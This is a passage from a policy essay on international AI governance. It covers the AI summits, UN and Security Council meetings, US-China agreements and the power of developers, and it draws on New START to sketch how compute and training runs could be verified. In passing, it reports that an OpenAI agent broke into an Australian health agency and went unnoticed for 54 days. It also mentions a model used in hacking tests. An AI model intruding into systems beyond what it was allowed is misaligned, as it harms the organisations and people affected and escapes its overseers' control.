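Published weights leave a dangerous gap in national regulation. American officials could hold back American models that were unusually good at hacking, but they had no power over Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the model used for the Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's test. However carefully Norway and the United States regulate, a Firefox user in Norway is exposed if one permissive country lets such a model be published. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. According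 to Chatham House, such limits would make Chinese models less attractive abroad. They would also narrow the gap, even if Beijing imposed them for other reasons.

Governments disagree about how soon a company must report an AI incident, what it must say and whom it must tell. Fritz and Giardini note that Brazil and the EU are adding AI reports to those that cybersecurity and data protection laws already require. In an emergency, staff could spend hours filling in forms when they should be stopping the damage. Yet a country that doesn't require companies to report incidents may hear nothing for weeks, as Australia did. Governments could fix most of this without a common AI law by agreeing on one short form and a staffed address in each country.

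## Whether rival states and companies would accept common rules

Even a shared form for reporting AI incidents is useful only if governments adopt it and companies fill it in honestly. Limits on training or release would require far more from both. The United States, China and a few developers would have to consent to them, or other countries would have to penalize them for refusing. Governments now discuss AI in several forums, but they have not agreed on any limit on frontier models under which rivals could verify each other's compliance.

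### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The meeting began a series of summits, and each host has chosen its own theme.

| Summit | Main theme | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Signed | Did not sign, though the Chinese company Zhipu joined 15 others in making safety promises |
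| Paris, February 2025 | "AI action", including investment and wider access | Refused to sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact", above all sharing the benefits | Signed | Signed |

Twenty-eight countries backed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm." More than 80 supported the voluntary New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Chesterman describes the change as whiplash. Within two years of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had renamed the safety institutes they set up around it, and many attendees of the Paris summit thought it was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

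The change of theme was partly a retreat, but it also reflected who took part. Many more governments without a frontier developer joined the later summits. These governments can do little about how companies train their models, but they can ask for affordable access to them. The summits have no permanent secretariat to follow up on old promises. The most specific promises were made at the Seoul summit, where 16 companies agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks and to say when they would stop developing a model. No government has the job of checking whether the companies keep those promises.

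### The first UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations gives every member state a seat, which the early summits did not. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The co-chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September.

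The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as the theme that stood out in the summary. France, Spain and UNICEF have since joined a coalition on the subject. According to EJIL: Talk!, the countries' own statements share another theme, universal access to AI and the ability to set conditions on it, and this is where the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

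The participants differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. But neither did the statement of Japan, a democracy that has signed the main human rights treaties, so silence on the subject in a short speech is weak evidence of opposition. The participants also said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security.

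Common ground therefore exists, but on issues where the leading powers have least to give up. Neither child protection nor wider access requires the United States or China to hold back a frontier developer.

The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is meant to go further, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Members can review the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel only in 2027 or 2028, according to Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). That review would be the chance to give them more power. Any member can propose a General Assembly resolution sooner, but such a resolution would not be binding.

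The Security Council can bind countries, and on 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI falls within the council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. Kratsios replied for the White House that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States has a veto, so the council cannot impose common rules on AI while that remains American policy.

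### What Washington and Beijing have written down

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. In November 2024, according to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

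Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more. Before the visit, economic officials from both countries met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

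The commitments from September are on paper. Those from the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, mostly are not.

| Step | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI, with another round in November | Written statements by both governments |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| A memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries | China's written statement, which says the two sides agreed to sign one |
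| Keeping AI under human control | China's written account of the Shenzhen meeting, as something Xi said |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | News reports of the Shenzhen meeting |
| A human in military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US Treasury secretary |

The quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the September texts are nearly identical, except that the U.S. text calls the technology "super intelligence". Each government has therefore told its own public that it agreed to the same two things. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese text as "light on details".

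The outcome of the November summit between the United States and China is less certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement without saying what the guardrails are. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi asks both countries to coordinate against its risks. It does not mention guardrails or military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation.

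Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military promise in a CNBC interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Either version would also be hard to verify, because nobody can tell from the wreckage whether an officer considered the computer's advice or approved it without thinking.

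The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, recommends a narrow, voluntary channel covering malfunctions, loss of control, theft, and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Incidents that one government plainly aimed at the other would go through other channels. Officials would exchange routine messages so that the channel still worked in an emergency.

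An article on the website China-US Focus calls an AI hotline "of questionable value", given the record of earlier hotlines. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Accidents may be easier to discuss, because the caller is offering a warning instead of demanding an explanation. But a government can warn only of accidents it knows about. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health agency instead of an Australian one, the US government could not have warned China for at least the 54 days that the company took to notice.

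Neither the American nor the Chinese government is well organised for talks on AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* lists nine American bodies with some part in frontier AI, none of which clearly controls testing, release decisions or diplomacy with China. It finds a similar problem in Beijing. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, add that China has not publicly said what it wants from the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose much of the agenda.

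The talks could still help if both governments prefer joint restraint to winning a race, because regular contact may persuade each that the other will hold back. But a government that meant to race would make the same reassuring statements, so talk alone can't do much to convince either side.

### The power of private developers

Even a firm agreement between the two governments would have to bind the companies that develop AI. Chesterman thinks the difficulty of doing this is the main obstacle to global governance. A few private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while international law mostly addresses states. He cites the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, in which UN members committed to making their technology laws comply with human rights law but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

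Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, stresses the difference in resources between regulators and technology companies. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while one estimate puts the big cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because regulators don't have to build data centres. The bigger problem is that agencies are short of skilled testers and often lack the legal authority to demand data.

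The reply to Chesterman is that companies remain subject to governments that choose to act. American officials made Anthropic withdraw two models within days of their release. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $35 billion of shares. Governments can also refuse to license a data centre, deny a developer chips, or prosecute its managers, and no AI company has comparable power over a major state.

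However, governments sometimes use their power against caution, as the US government did when it punished a developer for insisting on a limit. Early in 2026, Anthropic asked that the Pentagon not use its Claude models for lethal decisions or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

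Chesterman accepts that states still have formidable powers. The two sides differ mostly over what those powers can achieve. A government can stop a model's release without understanding the model, but to write a good rule for training, it needs to know how developers train models and what goes wrong. For now it learns most of that from the developers, which gives companies much influence over the content of common rules, though not a veto.

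The UN meetings of September 2026 are a fair test of how the companies use their influence. Amodei had just called for slower AI development. According to Stokel-Walker, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they agreed but did not help work out the details. Altman was due to brief the Security Council. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate, up from five speeches four years earlier.

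Oweke complained that companies kept asking governments to cooperate on safety, yet had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it. But people from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia do belong to a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses. A company gives up little by joining such a commission, so opening its training records to inspectors would be much better evidence that it accepts common rules.

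Chatham House expects companies to resist verification because it is costly and competition rewards secrecy. Anthropic has nonetheless admitted embedded evaluators, but it will not accept the longer waiting period that Amodei proposed unless its rivals must do so too. Companies, like states, want to know what their rivals are doing before they accept limits themselves.

### Counting warheads

The United States and Russia faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. Neither trusted the other or would let foreigners study its warheads, but their New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers.

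The two governments exchanged full lists of their missiles and bombers every six months. Each missile and bomber had an identifying number, and each side notified the other when it moved one to a new base or destroyed it. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. An inspection team named the base it wanted to see only after arriving in the country. Its hosts then listed the missiles there and the number of warheads on each, and the team picked one missile to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

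Inspecting a small sample of missiles was enough to make cheating risky. Suppose that Russia had put extra warheads on 5 of the 50 missiles at every base. A team that examined one missile at random would have had a one-in-ten chance of catching it. Ten such inspections in a year would have raised that chance to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Satellites also helped, because the treaty barred both sides from hiding their missiles from them, and silos and submarines are hard to conceal.

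New START's negotiators limited only the weapons they could count. The United States and Russia had thousands more warheads in storage, which the treaty did not cover because nobody had agreed on a way to verify them. The treaty was cautious and still left each side able to destroy the other, and it drew on two decades of inspections under earlier agreements.

Verification also lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year. The United States knew of the refusal at once but could not send its inspectors back. The treaty expired in February 2026.

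### Chips, buildings and training records

An agreement on AI could use much of this method. Inspectors would check chips instead of missiles, using three kinds of evidence.

| What they check | How they check it | What it reveals | How a cheat could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Compare factory and sales records with the owners' declarations, then look for randomly chosen serial numbers | How much computing power a country has and where | Use smuggled chips, or chips from a secret factory |
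| Data centres | Use satellite images and electricity records to find sites, then visit them to count chips and see how they are connected | Layout, security and perhaps military customers | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Training runs | Compare the developer's records with traces left by the chips, and repeat part of the run | Code, data and model weights, unless something shields them | Falsify the records, or train on chips that leave no trace |

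Counting chips is the option closest to New START and needs the least new technology. The count could begin at TSMC's factories, though China would have to open its own chip factories to inspectors. Inspectors would also need to find the chips already in circulation, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably brought into China.

Counting chips does not show what they are doing. To check this, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that each chip periodically record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, which changes if they change but can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would keep its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would choose some fingerprints at random, and the developer would have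 to produce versions that matched them. Rerunning a short stretch of training would then show whether the stated data and code led from one version to the next.

Secrecy is the hardest part of agreeing on common rules. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to its confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. The Chinese objection is strong against inspectors who copy files, but weaker against a system like Shavit's. The rerun could take place on a sealed machine in the developer's own country that would show inspectors only whether the records matched, protecting secrets as the covers on the warheads did.

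Both sides would also have to trust the monitoring devices, though. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor" that would let someone track or disable them. Nvidia denied that they did. A government with that suspicion would be reluctant to allow American monitoring devices in its best data centres. China and the United States could design the devices jointly and take apart random samples, but that would take time.

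The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it helps the other side attack. Sometimes no arrangement does both. For example, a list of every large data centre would help inspectors, but it would also show an enemy what to target.

### What is ready

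*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, is among the most detailed technical studies of how states could check compliance with common rules. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

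Some checks could begin sooner, because inspectors need less technology if an agreement sets a higher limit. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, would take 1,000 H100 chips about a month at 40 per cent of their rated speed. With cooling, those chips would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes. A developer could hide that load in an ordinary factory. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 500 times as much computing, or 100,000 chips for nearly five months. It would draw some 140 megawatts, which satellites and electricity records would probably reveal.

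Rivals could therefore monitor a limit on the largest runs with fairly crude methods, whereas MIRI's ceiling would depend much more on finding every chip. But better algorithms would make the looser limit useless sooner.

### How much checking is enough

In the restraint game, racing stopped paying once *pF* exceeded 1, where *p* is the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check the records of *n* chips at random, they catch it with a probability of about

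1 − 0.999ⁿ

With a penalty of 5, inspectors need a detection chance above 20 per cent, which means checking 224 chips. With a penalty of 2, they need more than 50 per cent, or about 700 chips. If winning the race alone is worth 10 instead of 4, *pF* must exceed 7. Even a penalty of 8 then requires a detection chance of almost 90 per cent, so inspectors would have to check about 2,100 chips, which is still only about 0.2 per cent of the million.

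Random checks of declared chips are effective and inexpensive, so a careful cheat would use undeclared ones. Inspectors could then examine every declared chip and find nothing, so they would have to rely on electricity records, missing serial numbers and people willing to talk. If each of these had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the undeclared site, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. That would deter a country facing a penalty of 2 in the original game, but if winning alone were worth 10, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

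Inspectors also have to find the training run in time. Under New START, which contained no fines, the penalty for cheating was that the other side would notice the extra warheads and add its own. A few hundred extra warheads would have gained a cheat little in the meantime. A country that broke an AI agreement might have its new model in a month, before its rival received the next six-monthly declaration. To catch it before the run ended, inspectors would need monitors that report every few days, which engineers have yet to finish and test.
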